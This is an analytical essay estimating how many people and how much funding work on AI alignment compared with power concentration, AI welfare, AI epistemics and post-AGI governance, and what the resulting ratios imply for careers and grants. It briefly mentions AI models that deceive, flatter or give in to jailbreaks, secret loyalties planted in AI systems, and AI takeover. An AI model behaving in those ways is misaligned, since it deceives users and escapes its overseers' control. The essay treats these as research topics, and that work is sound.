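In 2024 the Future of Life Institute asked for designs of global institutions that could govern AGI, which is post-AGI governance by any definition. It selected six, according to the grants directory Granted AI. These were among 16 grants, worth $240,000 in total, that the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced that July. The other ten funded research on AI and the United Nations' development goals. If all 16 grants were the same size, the six designs received $15,000 each, or $90,000 in total. The Formation Research award in the power concentration programme adds perhaps $300,000, the average grant if the institute spent the full $4 million on 13 projects.

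Coefficient also has a much larger call, which could exceed all the other funding in the field, depending on how it is classified. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes $10 million to $30 million for research and policy on health and wellbeing as AI transforms the world, with particular attention to people in low- and middle-income countries. Coefficient is paying for work on how the benefits and risks of AI will affect poorer people, not for new medical AI tools, and post-AGI governance includes the question of who gets what. Under the main-purpose rule, most of these grants probably belong under global health, but a project on how to share the income from AI with poor countries would be hard to exclude. If only 5% of the money went to such projects, they would get $500,000 to $1.5 million, more than the six designs and the Formation Research award combined.

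For AI epistemics, the Mila project on manipulation is again worth about $300,000 on average. At the top stipend of $50,000, even 20 fellows in the Future of Life Foundation's 2025 programme would have cost only $1 million. In November 2026 the prediction-market company Manifold Markets said that funders on Lightcone Commons had decided to grant it $275,000. People used prediction markets long before language models existed, so the grant belongs under AI epistemics only if the company uses it for something like AI forecasters.

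These scattered grants don't support an estimate, because they are only the ones that are easy to find. They add up to perhaps $1 million or $2 million for epistemics over more than two years, and less than that for post-AGI governance. Forethought and the AI Objectives Institute have staff to pay, so they must have other funding. An analyst could get much closer by looking up the grants to each organisation in the staff count and multiplying them by the share of the organisation's time used in that count. The money and staff figures would then also use the same definition.

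### Grants and funders with several aims

How one mixed grant is counted can greatly change the total for a small field. Redwood mainly does technical alignment but is also interested in power concentration, and its grant of $35 million a year would normally go entirely under alignment. If Redwood spent 5% of the grant on ways to stop people from planting secret loyalties in AI systems, that would be $1.75 million a year. Moving this amount to power concentration would take 0.3% off the $566 million in Manifund's table for 2025. It would add more than 40% to the power concentration total if that were $4 million, and nearly 80% if it were the $2.2 million estimated from the nine summaries.

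There is no record of how Redwood divides its time, so 5% is only an example. An analyst could ask Redwood, or split the grant according to the share of its recent papers on each subject. Giving each grant a single label, as is common, will nearly always favour the larger field, because organisations with several interests tend to be known for the most popular one.

The same difficulty arises with a whole funder, the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic, whose three interests within AI safety are preventing misuse, AI welfare, and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Manifund puts Macroscopic's AI giving in 2025 at $30 million but doesn't break it down by interest. If Macroscopic had split the money equally, AI welfare would have received $10 million, several times Birnbaum's figure for the field. Even a 5% share would have been $1.5 million, which could still be a third or more of all the money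 in the field.

The lower share is more likely. AI governance is the only AI programme on Macroscopic's staff page, and an organisation that gave $10 million a year to AI welfare would probably have someone in charge of it. Some of Macroscopic's welfare money also went through the consortium with Longview, so adding its share to Longview's awards would count part of it twice. Double-counting $1 million would be a serious error in a field this small.

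The 2026 figure of $100 million needs even more care. Manifund says that for funders with several causes it counts only AI safety giving, but this figure comes from a job advertisement in which Macroscopic said how much it planned to donate that year. That total presumably includes animal welfare and what Macroscopic calls reason and democracy, so applying an AI welfare percentage to all of it would be a mistake. Macroscopic could clear up most of the uncertainty by publishing a list of its grants with one line about each.

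## Checking the counts and turning them into ratios

Errors in either count carry over into the staffing ratio, so it makes sense to check both counts before dividing one by the other. Four checks work on almost any published figure: counting again by another method, working out how many people the field's funding could employ, tracing the figure to its source, and asking whether the publisher benefits from a low number.

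### Four checks

A list of organisations, like McAleese's, misses people who work elsewhere. Published papers, job advertisements and the subject tags that researchers choose for their Google Scholar profiles can turn up some of them. McAleese found 45 researchers with the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, nearly seven times as many. His own count of non-technical staff grew about fivefold over the same period, so both methods show rapid growth. The tag counts don't confirm his total of 500, because they cover different people. A campaigner at Pause AI has no reason to keep a Scholar profile, and a law professor might add the tag because the subject is in fashion but spend only a week a year on it.

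Two lists of names are more useful than two totals, because the overlap helps estimate how many people both lists miss. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. Suppose staff pages name 60 people in a field, recent papers name 40, and 30 people are on both lists. The staff pages then include three-quarters of the authors. If they also include three-quarters of everyone else in the field, it has 80 people, although the two lists together name only 70. This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Well-known researchers tend to be on both, so the true number would probably be above 80. AI welfare would be a good field to try this on, since the Digital Minds Newsletter already provides one of the lists.

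If employing someone for a year costs $150,000 to $250,000, including taxes and a share of the office and administration, a field with $5 million a year can support 20 to 33 people. Five million dollars is the most that "low millions" could mean in Birnbaum's estimate for AI welfare. It would support somewhat fewer than the 30 to 50 people who seem to have worked full-time in the field in early 2026, and $2 million would support only 8 to 13. But grants don't have to cover everyone, because universities pay many of the philosophers and Anthropic pays its own staff. The funding estimate and the headcount are compatible if funding was near the top of Birnbaum's range.

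By the same calculation, the $566 million in Manifund's 2025 table for AI safety as a whole would pay for about 2,300 to 3,800 people. McAleese counted about 1,100, some of whom work for companies and governments and don't need grants. Computing costs, training programmes, and grants that cover several years must explain part of the gap, but they probably don't explain all of it. The gap is therefore another reason to think that McAleese's technical count was too low, as his readers had already suggested.

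Tracing a figure to its source matters most when several estimates seem to agree. McAleese's first post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), listed earlier estimates of 300 people from 80,000 Hours, 100 to 200 from an EA Forum post, and about 150 from a LessWrong post. McAleese also arrived at 300, but only for technical research, while the 80,000 Hours figure included governance and advocacy, so the match was a coincidence. 80,000 Hours has since drawn on McAleese's posts for both Hilton's revised count and the 2026 career guide, so the two sources are no longer independent.

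The guide from 80,000 Hours says that only tens of people focus directly on power concentration, but the footnote to that sentence cites a table in a history of the world economy, evidently by mistake. The figure probably comes from the "few dozen people" in Hadshar's profile, which 80,000 Hours published a few months earlier. If so, these two figures are also a single estimate.

80,000 Hours encourages people to change careers, so it has a reason to prefer low numbers. In its guide, it says that far too few people work on these risks and that a reader who switches could be among the first 10,000. Yet several of its choices make the alignment field look larger. It included governance staff in its figure for alignment and control, and its spending chart put the field at $1 billion, an upper estimate it said it used to be conservative. The claim about the first 10,000 would also be true whether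 the field had 600 people or 3,000. Its interest in low numbers is therefore a minor concern for the alignment count. It matters more for power concentration, which 80,000 Hours also wants people to work on, because a larger alignment figure makes the power concentration field look smaller by comparison.

### Krueger's objection

An accurate narrow count can still give the wrong idea of who is helping. David Krueger, an AI professor, raised this objection in a 2023 comment on *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, where he wrote that playing up neglectedness was somewhat likely to be counterproductive. His research group is in McAleese's table with 15 FTEs, as many as OpenAI.

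Krueger's main complaint was that the count discounted many researchers whose work was technically no different from the work it included. He also thought it encouraged an "us-vs-them" attitude. He argued that nobody knows which research will reduce the risk most, and that what agreement there is comes partly from an insular community. More AI researchers were becoming worried about the risk on their own, and he thought it would be a mistake to tell them, even by accident, that they didn't count.

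One reply is that a narrow count is meant for a different question. Hilton counted only direct work and left out wider work on AI safety and ethics, even though much of it seemed relevant. Someone choosing a career can reasonably want that number, because people who have made a problem their main purpose are more likely to notice the parts nobody is covering.

The reply works only if people who quote the number keep the word "directly". Krueger is right that the narrow count understates how much useful research exists. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes him as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone who wants to recruit them to a religion. A researcher with colleagues like that had good reason to call her work something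 else. The undercount may also be growing, because as safety research becomes more respectable, more university researchers are likely to do some of it without joining any of the organisations on McAleese's list.

Weighting people by how relevant their work is would avoid having to either count them fully or leave them out. An 80,000 Hours guide does this with money for pandemics. The world spends around $130 billion a year on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks, but most of that wouldn't help against a new engineered virus. The guide therefore cites biosecurity expert Greg Lewis's estimate of $1 billion to $10 billion, which takes relevance into account.

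Weighting people by how relevant their work is could change the counts for small fields far more than the count for alignment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 university researchers outside the safety organisations do work that is a tenth as relevant to alignment as a specialist's. They would add 200 FTEs to about 600. If 10,000 competition lawyers, election monitors and journalists do work that is a hundredth as relevant to AI-enabled power concentration, they would add 100 FTEs to about 16. The ratio between the two fields would fall from 38 to 7. Krueger was writing about alignment, but his objection applies most strongly to a field with a few specialists and a large, older profession doing related work.

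### Counts that don't match

A ratio can mislead when its two numbers come from different kinds of count. Birnbaum gives "a few thousand" full-time researchers for AI safety and fewer than 50 full-time workers for digital minds. If a few thousand means 3,000, the ratio is at least 60. Most of that comes from comparing a broad count of AI safety with a strict count of digital minds. Strict counts of both fields give a ratio of 13, using 50 people for digital minds and McAleese's technical total for AI safety, which would have been about 650 by January 2026, when Birnbaum wrote. Broad counts of both give a ratio of 20, using 3,000 people in AI safety and the 150 at the Eleos conference.

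Mismatched dates can instead make the ratio too low. Hilton's methods gave 312 technical researchers in 2022. Dividing that by the roughly 46 people working on AI welfare in late 2026 would give about 7, less than half the ratio when both counts come from the same year. Even a ratio with matching dates goes out of date if the fields grow at different speeds. If alignment grew by 25% a year and a small field by 50%, the ratio would fall by a sixth every year.

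Dividing full-time equivalents (FTEs) by a headcount also makes the gap look too small. If the few dozen people working on power concentration number 36, dividing the 600 FTEs in alignment by that headcount gives a ratio of 17. But most of the 36 work on the subject part time and amount to perhaps 16 FTEs, so the ratio should be about 38.

It therefore helps to note each number's date, unit and inclusion rule before comparing two numbers. If one of these differs and no better figure exists, the ratio can still be useful as an upper or lower limit. For example, Birnbaum's "fewer than 50" gives a minimum for the ratio in January 2026, if the alignment figure isn't too high.

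### Working out a ratio and its range

If we estimate that 1,000 people work in alignment and 40 in another field, the ratio is 25 to 1. If the first estimate is right within a factor of 2, the true number is between 500 and 2,000. If the second is right within a factor of 3, the true number is between about 13 and 120.

Multiplying the two factors is a common mistake that overstates the likely error in the ratio. It gives a factor of 6, or a range of 4 to 150, but the ratio would be that far off only if both counts were wrong by the full amount in opposite directions. That is unlikely if the errors are independent. One count may be nearly right when the other is badly wrong, or both may be too low, in which case the errors partly cancel.

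Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to combine the factors in the usual way for independent errors: square them, add the squares and take the square root. The combined factor is

exp(√((ln 2)² + (ln 3)²)) = exp(√(0.48 + 1.21)) = exp(1.30) ≈ 3.67

Dividing and multiplying 25 by 3.67 gives a range of about 7 to 92. If both errors are roughly lognormal, this range has the same confidence level as the ranges that went into it, so two 90% ranges give a combined 90% range.

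Most of the uncertainty in the ratio comes from the smaller field. An exact count of the people working on alignment would narrow the range only to 8–75, while an exact count of the smaller field would narrow it to 12.5–50. A researcher with one free day would therefore reduce the uncertainty more by listing the 40 people in the smaller field.

A factor of 2 seems about right for the alignment count. Hilton's three methods give results that typically differ from their geometric mean by a factor of about 1.75, and his final 90% interval runs from half his estimate to two and a half times it. For the four smaller fields, the ranges in the earlier counts can serve as the second factor. The central figure for each range in the table is its geometric mean, and the alignment count is from about the same date. The alignment figure for 2026 is McAleese's total extrapolated at recent growth rates.

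| Field | Date | FTEs in alignment | FTEs in the field (range) | Staffing ratio | Range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | Late 2025 | 600 | 16 (10 to 25) | 38 | 16 to 86 |
| AI welfare | Late 2026 | 750 | 46 (35 to 60) | 16 | 8 to 34 |
| AI epistemics | 2026 | 750 | 26 (10 to 69) | 29 | 9 to 95 |
| Post-AGI governance | 2026 | 750 | 18 (8 to 41) | 42 | 14 to 122 |

Even at the low ends of these ranges, alignment has about eight times as many people as AI welfare, and the gap is larger for the other three. Only a large error or a much wider definition of the small fields would eliminate any of these gaps.

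The ranges rest on judgement, and the one for power concentration is probably too narrow. It is based on reading "a few dozen" as 36 people. If the phrase could mean anything from 25 to 60, and between a tenth and a half of those people work full time, the field has 7 to 36 FTEs. The central ratio stays at 38, but its range widens to 13–110. The AI welfare figure leaves out part-time workers. If they add 10 FTEs, the ratio falls from 16 to about 13.

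The ratios can't support a ranking of the four fields from most to least neglected. Their ranges overlap heavily, though this alone doesn't rule out a ranking, because an error in the alignment count shifts all four ratios together. Comparing the small fields directly is better because it leaves out the alignment count. AI welfare has about two and a half times as many people as post-AGI governance, with a range of 1.1 to 6, so it is probably the larger field. AI epistemics could have anywhere from less than half as many people as post-AGI governance to five times as many.

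Each ratio also depends on splitting the work into four fields. Together the small fields have about 106 FTEs, so alignment has about seven people for each person in them.

### When the errors go together

The calculation assumed independent errors, but both counts often come from similar sources. If a and b are the logarithms of the two factors and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the combined factor becomes exp(√(a² + b² − 2ρab)). The table shows the effect on the 25 to 1 example.

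| Correlation between the errors | Combined factor | Range of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 17 to 38 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 10 to 65 |
| 0 | 3.7 | 7 to 92 |
| −0.5 | 4.8 | 5 to 120 |
| −1 | 6 | 4 to 150 |

The errors in two counts are likely to be positively correlated when one person counts both fields in the same way. Someone who uses only the staff pages of specialist organisations will miss university researchers in both fields. If this leaves out a third of each field, the ratio will still be right, though both counts will be too low. But the missing shares may differ. If universities employ half of the people in AI welfare and a quarter of those in alignment, the ratio of alignment to AI welfare staff will come out at 1.5 times its true value.

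Errors in the two counts can be negatively correlated when the person counting already has a conclusion in mind. Someone who believes that a field is neglected may count every doubtful person in alignment and none in the small field, while judging each one honestly. The best protection is to write down the rule for whom to include before counting, and apply it to both fields. Work that serves two fields adds little to the correlation, because nearly all of the error it causes is in the small field, where the factor of 3 already includes it.

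Some positive correlation seems more likely than none for the four ratios above, because McAleese's tables supplied the alignment count and much of the epistemics and governance counts. The true ranges for epistemics and governance may therefore be a little narrower than the table shows. Relying on this would be unwise without evidence of how many people the tables miss in each field.

### Research by AI agents

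These figures count only humans, but by 2026 AI was doing some of the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well AI agents could do one part of alignment research without human help. They chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, flattery, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed and tested ways to retrain a small model, and shared their results on a forum. A run lasted up to 48 hours, and each attempt had about half an hour of training on one chip. A separate program scored each retrained model on public tests that the agents hadn't seen.

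The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to larger models and to a test the agents had not been aiming at. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method, together covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

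This wasn't a fair contest, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as one. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck in the scoring probably helped it. The strongest researchers at the AI companies might also have done better than the 28. A second comparison is harder to dismiss. Thirty runs that started from a human idea did no better than thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, so human suggestions seem to have made little difference for this kind of work.

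A headcount would include this project's three authors and perhaps a few days of work by the 28 researchers. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all the runs, but none of that work would appear on a staff page. At $4 an hour, an agent working 1,800 hours a year costs $7,200, not including the chips for its experiments. Employing one researcher might cost $200,000, which would pay for about 28 such agents. If each did a tenth as much useful work as a person, they would amount to nearly three FTEs. The tenth is a guess, and nobody yet has a good way to measure it.

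The agents also worked under favourable conditions, because they received a score after every attempt and could see whether they were making progress. Much of alignment research has no such score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research on vaguer problems could contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Developers might then wrongly believe they had aligned the next model. Counting that research as effort would overstate how much was going into the problem. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They add that harder faults may appear only when an agent works for days, which would leave time for far fewer attempts.

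The other fields probably won't all gain equally. AI epistemics has the best prospects, because researchers can check forecasts against outcomes and factual claims against sources. Three of the ten faults in the experiment concern it directly: agreeing with a user's false belief, making claims that a source doesn't support, and answering confidently without knowing. In power concentration, agents could help search models for secret loyalties, which is close to what they already do in alignment. They would find it much harder to show that a new law would stop a coup.

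AI welfare lacks an accepted test for whether a system is suffering. An agent could easily train a model to report that it is content, but the score would improve whether or not anything had changed for the model. Post-AGI governance has the slowest feedback, since it may take decades to learn whether a treaty on space or a new form of company works. Agents can still read, summarise and draft in these fields, which could help a group of five people a lot. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from one run, the agents' score fell from about 29% to 21%, though a single run is weak evidence. Every field could add a literature review to its own process.

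If AI agents help alignment more than the other fields, the staffing ratios understate the difference in how much work gets done. For example, if agents raised the output of alignment researchers by 50% and of people in post-AGI governance by 10%, the staffing ratio of 42 would correspond to an output ratio of 57. If they raised both by 50%, the output ratio would also be 42, however many agents each field used.

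Future counts could ask organisations how much they spend on AI agents for research on each subject, and report that spending separately from the number of staff. Combining the two would require estimating how much human work an hour of an agent's work equals, and that estimate would be different for building a benchmark for flattery than for developing a theory of AI rights.

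## What the ratios say about where the next person or dollar should go

A staffing ratio compares the sizes of two fields, but someone choosing a career or a grant wants to know what one more person or dollar would achieve in each. The usual way to get from sizes to advice is 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which splits the value of an extra person into three factors. Scale is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Solvability is the share of the remaining problem they would solve by doubling the effort. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra person increases the effort. As an equation:

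good done per extra person = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra person)

The inner terms cancel, leaving good done per extra person. Splitting this up helps only because the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Solvability was a qualitative score until 2017, when 80,000 Hours redefined it as the effect of doubling the resources going to a problem so that the mathematics would work. It admitted that assigning the scores was still difficult.

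### How a headcount becomes advice

The third factor depends on the headcount. One person who joins a field of 40 increases its effort by 2.5%, while one who joins a field of 1,000 increases it by 0.1%. If the two problems are equally large, and a 1% increase in effort solves the same share of each, the newcomer achieves 25 times as much in the smaller field. This assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort brings the same progress, whether a field grows from 40 people to 80 or from 1,000 to 2,000.

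Returns diminish because people tend to do the most promising work first. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who studied how to set research priorities at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that returns should be roughly logarithmic in any area with many separate problems. New drug approvals in the United States fit this pattern, because they followed a roughly straight line over time while the resources behind them grew exponentially. He expected the rule to break down very early in a field, when returns may be higher. He also cited Roland Wagner-Döbler's study, which found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields and a square-root pattern in new ones. The study measured progress by counting first-rate contributors, and Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure how good a measure that was. With square-root returns, a field has to quadruple in size to achieve twice as much. All four small fields are new, so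 both cases are worth working out.

The value of the next person can be written as

S / N^η

where S combines scale and solvability, N is the number of people already in the field, and η (the Greek letter eta) determines how quickly returns diminish. Logarithmic returns correspond to η = 1 and square-root returns to η = 0.5. Suppose again that alignment has 1,000 people, the smaller field has 40, and S is the same for both. At η = 1 the next person achieves 25 times as much in the smaller field. At η = 0.5 the advantage is √25, or 5.

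The advice reverses when the smaller field's S falls below 4% of alignment's at η = 1, or below 20% at η = 0.5. The actual staffing ratios run from 16 to 42, so the break-even point is between 2% and 6% at η = 1 and between 15% and 25% at η = 0.5. Someone who thinks a field's S is more than a quarter of alignment's would therefore favor that field under either assumption. For someone who thinks it is a tenth, the choice depends on how fast returns diminish.

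Few people could defend an estimate of S to within a factor of 10. Suppose the best guess is that S is the same for both fields, but it could be ten times larger in either one. After adding the error in the counts, the smaller field's advantage could be anywhere from 1.8 to 350 at η = 1, and from about 0.5 to 55 at η = 0.5. Exact headcounts would narrow the range at η = 1 only to 2.5–250. Better evidence about what these fields can achieve would narrow it far more than better counts would.

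80,000 Hours scores problems on a scale where two points stand for a factor of 10, and it treats a gap of three points or less as a close call. A factor of 25 is 2.8 points, so by that standard a 25 to 1 ratio between two otherwise equal fields isn't enough to show which is better to join, even at η = 1.

S and N also have to describe the same field, and a narrow definition can make alignment look neglected too. In *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, Nguyen and Barnett define alignment as making sure that superintelligent AI systems share human values or follow human instructions. As far as they know, the people doing this are at the Alignment Research Center, probably at a newly announced group called Sequent, and at various universities or working alone. They treat evaluations, control and policy as indirect work.

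By that definition, alignment could be as small as AI welfare, and its neglect would be just as good a reason to join it. But people doing the indirect work have presumably tried some of the promising ideas already. 80,000 Hours gives such problems a lower solvability score for this reason, since doubling the direct effort achieves less when people in neighbouring fields have made progress. The same correction applies to power concentration, to the extent that competition lawyers and election monitors are helping.

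### The case for moving people and money

MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) argues for moving people into the smaller fields. He thinks the problems AGI will bring, apart from technical alignment and biological risks, together matter at least as much as those two, so people who move into these areas are generally more valuable than additional technical safety researchers. He first wrote the argument as a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum. Finnveden had written his *Memo on some neglected topics* for the same event two years earlier, to help the organisers decide how much community-building should focus on AI safety.

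MacAskill expects alignment to attract people without much further persuasion. Programmes such as MATS train a steady supply of them, and some AI companies offer starting pay of around $1 million a year, including shares. A public campaigner earns much less and gets more abuse. If these incentives last, turning down an alignment job probably leaves a smaller gap than turning down a job in one of the other fields, which have hardly any such training programmes.

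The first people to work on a problem also have the advantage of choosing from all the projects nobody has tried. They learn whether the problem is solvable, which helps everyone who comes later. Power concentration is an encouraging example, if Forethought's few researchers influenced the 80,000 Hours ranking as much as Forethought says. The next few people to join a large alignment team would struggle to have as much influence on what others work on, although a high ranking doesn't by itself make the world safer.

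Even if the other problems are together as important as alignment, the next person would not necessarily achieve much more in one of them than in alignment. If the four fields together had the same S as alignment and shared it equally, each would have a quarter. At η = 1, the next person would still achieve 4 to 10 times as much in one of them as in alignment. At η = 0.5, they would achieve only 1 to 1.6 times as much, a difference too small to matter given the other uncertainties.

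### How the answer depends on alignment

If misaligned AI systems took control, they would probably put most other goals out of reach, so having agreed on fair rules for sharing resources would be of little use. MacAskill concedes that his main arguments might seem very weak to someone who thinks takeover is very likely. Birnbaum similarly argues that preventing a catastrophe comes before AI welfare, because systems sophisticated enough to have interests may also be powerful enough to cause one.

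A simple model shows how likely takeover would have to be. Let p be the probability of takeover, and let q be the probability that, without a takeover, the small field's problem ruins the future anyway. Suppose that either event destroys all the value of the future. The chance of a good outcome is (1 − p)(1 − q). Solving alignment would raise it by p(1 − q), and solving the other problem would raise it by q(1 − p). If the two problems are equally solvable, the small field's S relative to alignment's is

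[q / (1 − q)] ÷ [p / (1 − p)]

which is the odds of the one disaster divided by the odds of the other. The table takes q as 10% and the staffing ratio as 25. An advantage below 1 means the next person should go to alignment.

| Probability of takeover | Small field's S relative to alignment's | Small field's advantage at η = 1 | Small field's advantage at η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 53 | 11 |
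| 20% | 0.44 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 0.03 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The advice reverses when the probability of takeover, p, reaches 74% at η = 1, or 36% at η = 0.5. If q is only 2%, it reverses at 34% and 9%, respectively. People who work on these risks disagree about p by more than that, so two of them could reasonably give opposite advice from the same headcounts.

In the model, if alignment proves easy, p falls and most of the remaining risk lies in the other fields, so people who kept joining alignment would be working on a mostly solved problem. Progress on alignment could also lower p while making power concentration more likely. Hadshar notes that someone planning a power grab might hesitate to rely on AI systems that could turn on them. Reliable alignment would remove that worry.

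Progress on the smaller problems can also raise or lower the risk of AI takeover. A single developer with no rivals would have less reason to cut corners on safety, so preventing concentration of power might preserve a dangerous race. Hadshar replies that the prospect of winning everything could make the race more reckless, and she thinks the net effect is unclear. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that concern for AI welfare might rule out some methods of alignment and control, and that giving AI systems more freedom could make a takeover easier. But systems that can pursue their goals openly have less reason to deceive anyone.

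Birnbaum adds, in favour of AI welfare, that much of the value people attribute to preventing extinction comes from vast future populations, most of them digital. If those minds had bad lives, preventing takeover would achieve much less. This is a good reason to want both problems solved, but it doesn't show that the work on digital minds has to happen now.

### What can wait for aligned AI

One objection to working on other problems applies even if AI takeover is unlikely. The objection is that preparing for these problems is useless if superintelligent AI turns out misaligned, and unnecessary if it turns out aligned, because aligned AI can solve them better than people can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some work. Searching by hand for new drugs, for example, matters only until AI can do it faster. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology, or for technology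 that shapes what people want, because both will probably arrive late. The four fields differ in how much of their work could wait.

Power concentration is probably the problem where the least work can be left until later. People who already hold some power, and have AI systems that will help them, should find it easier to take over than AI systems acting alone, so they could do it earlier, with less capable AI. Nobody else could then use an aligned superintelligence to restore the balance, because the people who took over would control it.

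In AI epistemics, systems that can disrupt public reasoning may arrive before systems that can competently limit the damage. Better AI wouldn't necessarily help, since procurement or privacy rules may stop officials from using it, or officials may prefer advisers who agree with them. Building trust and changing those rules takes time, but much of the technical work on tools could wait if companies or later models would produce them anyway.

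Some post-AGI governance work is time-sensitive. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to reach major new agreements on space by around 2027, and the last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. An agreement to share power also has to come before one rival wins the race. Until then, two rivals could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. But the decision about how to divide up other star systems can wait, and an agreement not to send out settlement probes for now would leave it to people with better advice.

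Of these problems, AI welfare has the sharpest split between work that seems urgent and work that could wait. Birnbaum thinks that later researchers, perhaps AI systems, would probably rediscover any fundamental insight into consciousness, and with better tools. People would still have to trust the answer, though, which might require having done much of the work themselves. The case for working on norms and company policies now is stronger. Birnbaum cites Mogensen's suggestion that factory farming may persist largely because it became entrenched before anyone reflected on it seriously. If the treatment of AI systems could become entrenched in the same way, the next grant should probably go to company policies on treating models before basic theory.

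The option to wait for aligned AI lowers S, but not to zero. If aligned AI would handle half of a field's problem soon enough, the value of working on it now halves. When two fields are otherwise equal and the ratio is 25, the advice to favor the smaller field reverses only if AI would handle more than 96% of that field's problem at η = 1, or more than 80% at η = 0.5. AI handling that much seems unlikely for power concentration but quite possible for the theory of consciousness.

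### Fields that are small for good reasons

80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only when others have bad reasons for neglecting a problem. Its example of a problem neglected for a good reason is ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of ill health. Few institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think that would be very hard.

A small headcount is some evidence of a small S. If everyone already worked where they would do the most good, one more person would achieve the same in every field, and a ratio of 25 would mean only that the smaller field's S was 4% of alignment's at η = 1, or 20% at η = 0.5. People don't choose their work nearly that well. 80,000 Hours argues that society greatly undervalues future generations, so people who care more about them can find good opportunities that others have left. Still, anyone who multiplies the full ratio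 by an optimistic guess at S is ignoring the evidence from headcount.

How much the evidence matters depends on the field. AI-driven power concentration is a new subject with few jobs, and alignment was just as small in 2015. Hadshar says that so few people have tried anything that nobody knows what works. AI welfare has a more serious problem because there is no accepted test for suffering, so a researcher could spend years on a policy and never learn whether it helped any system. Birnbaum thinks this work is significantly harder to justify and carry out than standard AI safety work.

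A field may also need a minimum number of people before it achieves much, because some work, such as negotiating a treaty, protects nobody until it is finished. If returns increase with size, η is negative. At η = −0.5, the next person would do five times as much good in alignment as in a field one twenty-fifth its size. 80,000 Hours expects increasing returns mostly within organisations, but accepts that they might occur in very small problem areas. Post-AGI governance, with roughly 18 people, could be one of these areas.

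The early members of such a field can still be valuable because they bring it closer to the threshold. For example, with invented numbers, if a field has 18 people, gains six a year, and needs 40 to get a treaty drafted and adopted, one extra person today brings the treaty forward by two months. Whether two months matter depends on what happens in the meantime. Alignment may also have a threshold, since a method that almost aligns a superintelligence could be little better than no method. If so, adding people to alignment wouldn't have diminishing returns until the field found a method that worked, even though hundreds of people already work on it.

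### Who moves, and what they do

The formula treats everyone as equally productive, but 80,000 Hours says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. An interpretability researcher might be ten times as productive in alignment as in space law. If S is the same for both and the ratio is 25, she should move at η = 1 and stay at η = 0.5. A new graduate with no specialist skills has less to lose by moving. People tend to underestimate how far their skills and interests can change, so the researcher's guess of ten may be too high.

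Donors can follow the ratios more closely than workers can, because a worker's skills may not transfer to another field. Donors still depend on finding good applicants in the fields they fund.

Work in a young field can also do harm. Hadshar warns that publicity about power grabs might give the wrong people ideas, and might also lead some people to try to seize power first if everyone believes that everyone else is trying to. Stricter government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power, but could make it easier for a government official to do so. She suggests concentrating on work that is difficult to misuse, such as transparency rules and alignment audits, and advises people without good judgement on these matters to work on something else.

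AI welfare has a similar problem with timing. Campaigners could turn people against the subject by making it political too soon, but norms are often easier to establish before an issue becomes polarised. People who build AI tools for reasoning might accidentally speed up more dangerous capabilities. In all these cases, S could be negative for some projects, and a small N would then increase the harm. One careless campaigner can damage the reputation of a field of 16 people far more easily than a field of 600. A small field therefore needs to be more selective than a large one, even though it has fewer people to choose from.

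### Ratios and target sizes

A ratio at best indicates which way the next person should go. It doesn't tell a funder or a careers adviser when to stop, and for that they need a target size. The formula can supply one, because people are well distributed when one more would achieve the same in every field. With 750 people in alignment, the smaller field should have

750 × (its S ÷ alignment's S)^(1/η)

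If AI welfare's S is a fifth of alignment's, its target is 150 people at η = 1 but 30 at η = 0.5. It already has more than 30, so someone who accepted both the one-fifth figure and η = 0.5 would conclude that it had enough people, despite a staffing ratio of 16.

Published targets rarely come with a calculation. Zershaaneh Qureshi wants to see a few hundred people working on AI decision-making tools, which is a guess about what would be good at this stage. She describes the area as immature and says a reader might do even more good on one of 80,000 Hours' top problems. If a few hundred means 300, AI epistemics would have to grow more than tenfold from about 26 people. One more person would then achieve 9% as much as one more would now if η = 1, or 29% as much if η = 0.5. For 300 to be the best size alongside 750 people in alignment, the field's S would have to be 40% of alignment's if η =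 1, or 63% if η = 0.5. Qureshi doesn't claim that 300 is the best size, since she is proposing a trial that could lead to more people joining if it goes well.

Hadshar's advice on power concentration is even further from what one would expect from the ratio. The field has only about one person for every 38 in alignment, yet she advises most people to keep the risk in mind while doing other work, because badly executed plans could backfire and there aren't many jobs. She thinks working on it directly is probably the best option for anyone well placed to do so. Headcounts would leave out someone in AI policy who follows the general advice, even if they stopped a rule that would have given one agency too much control.

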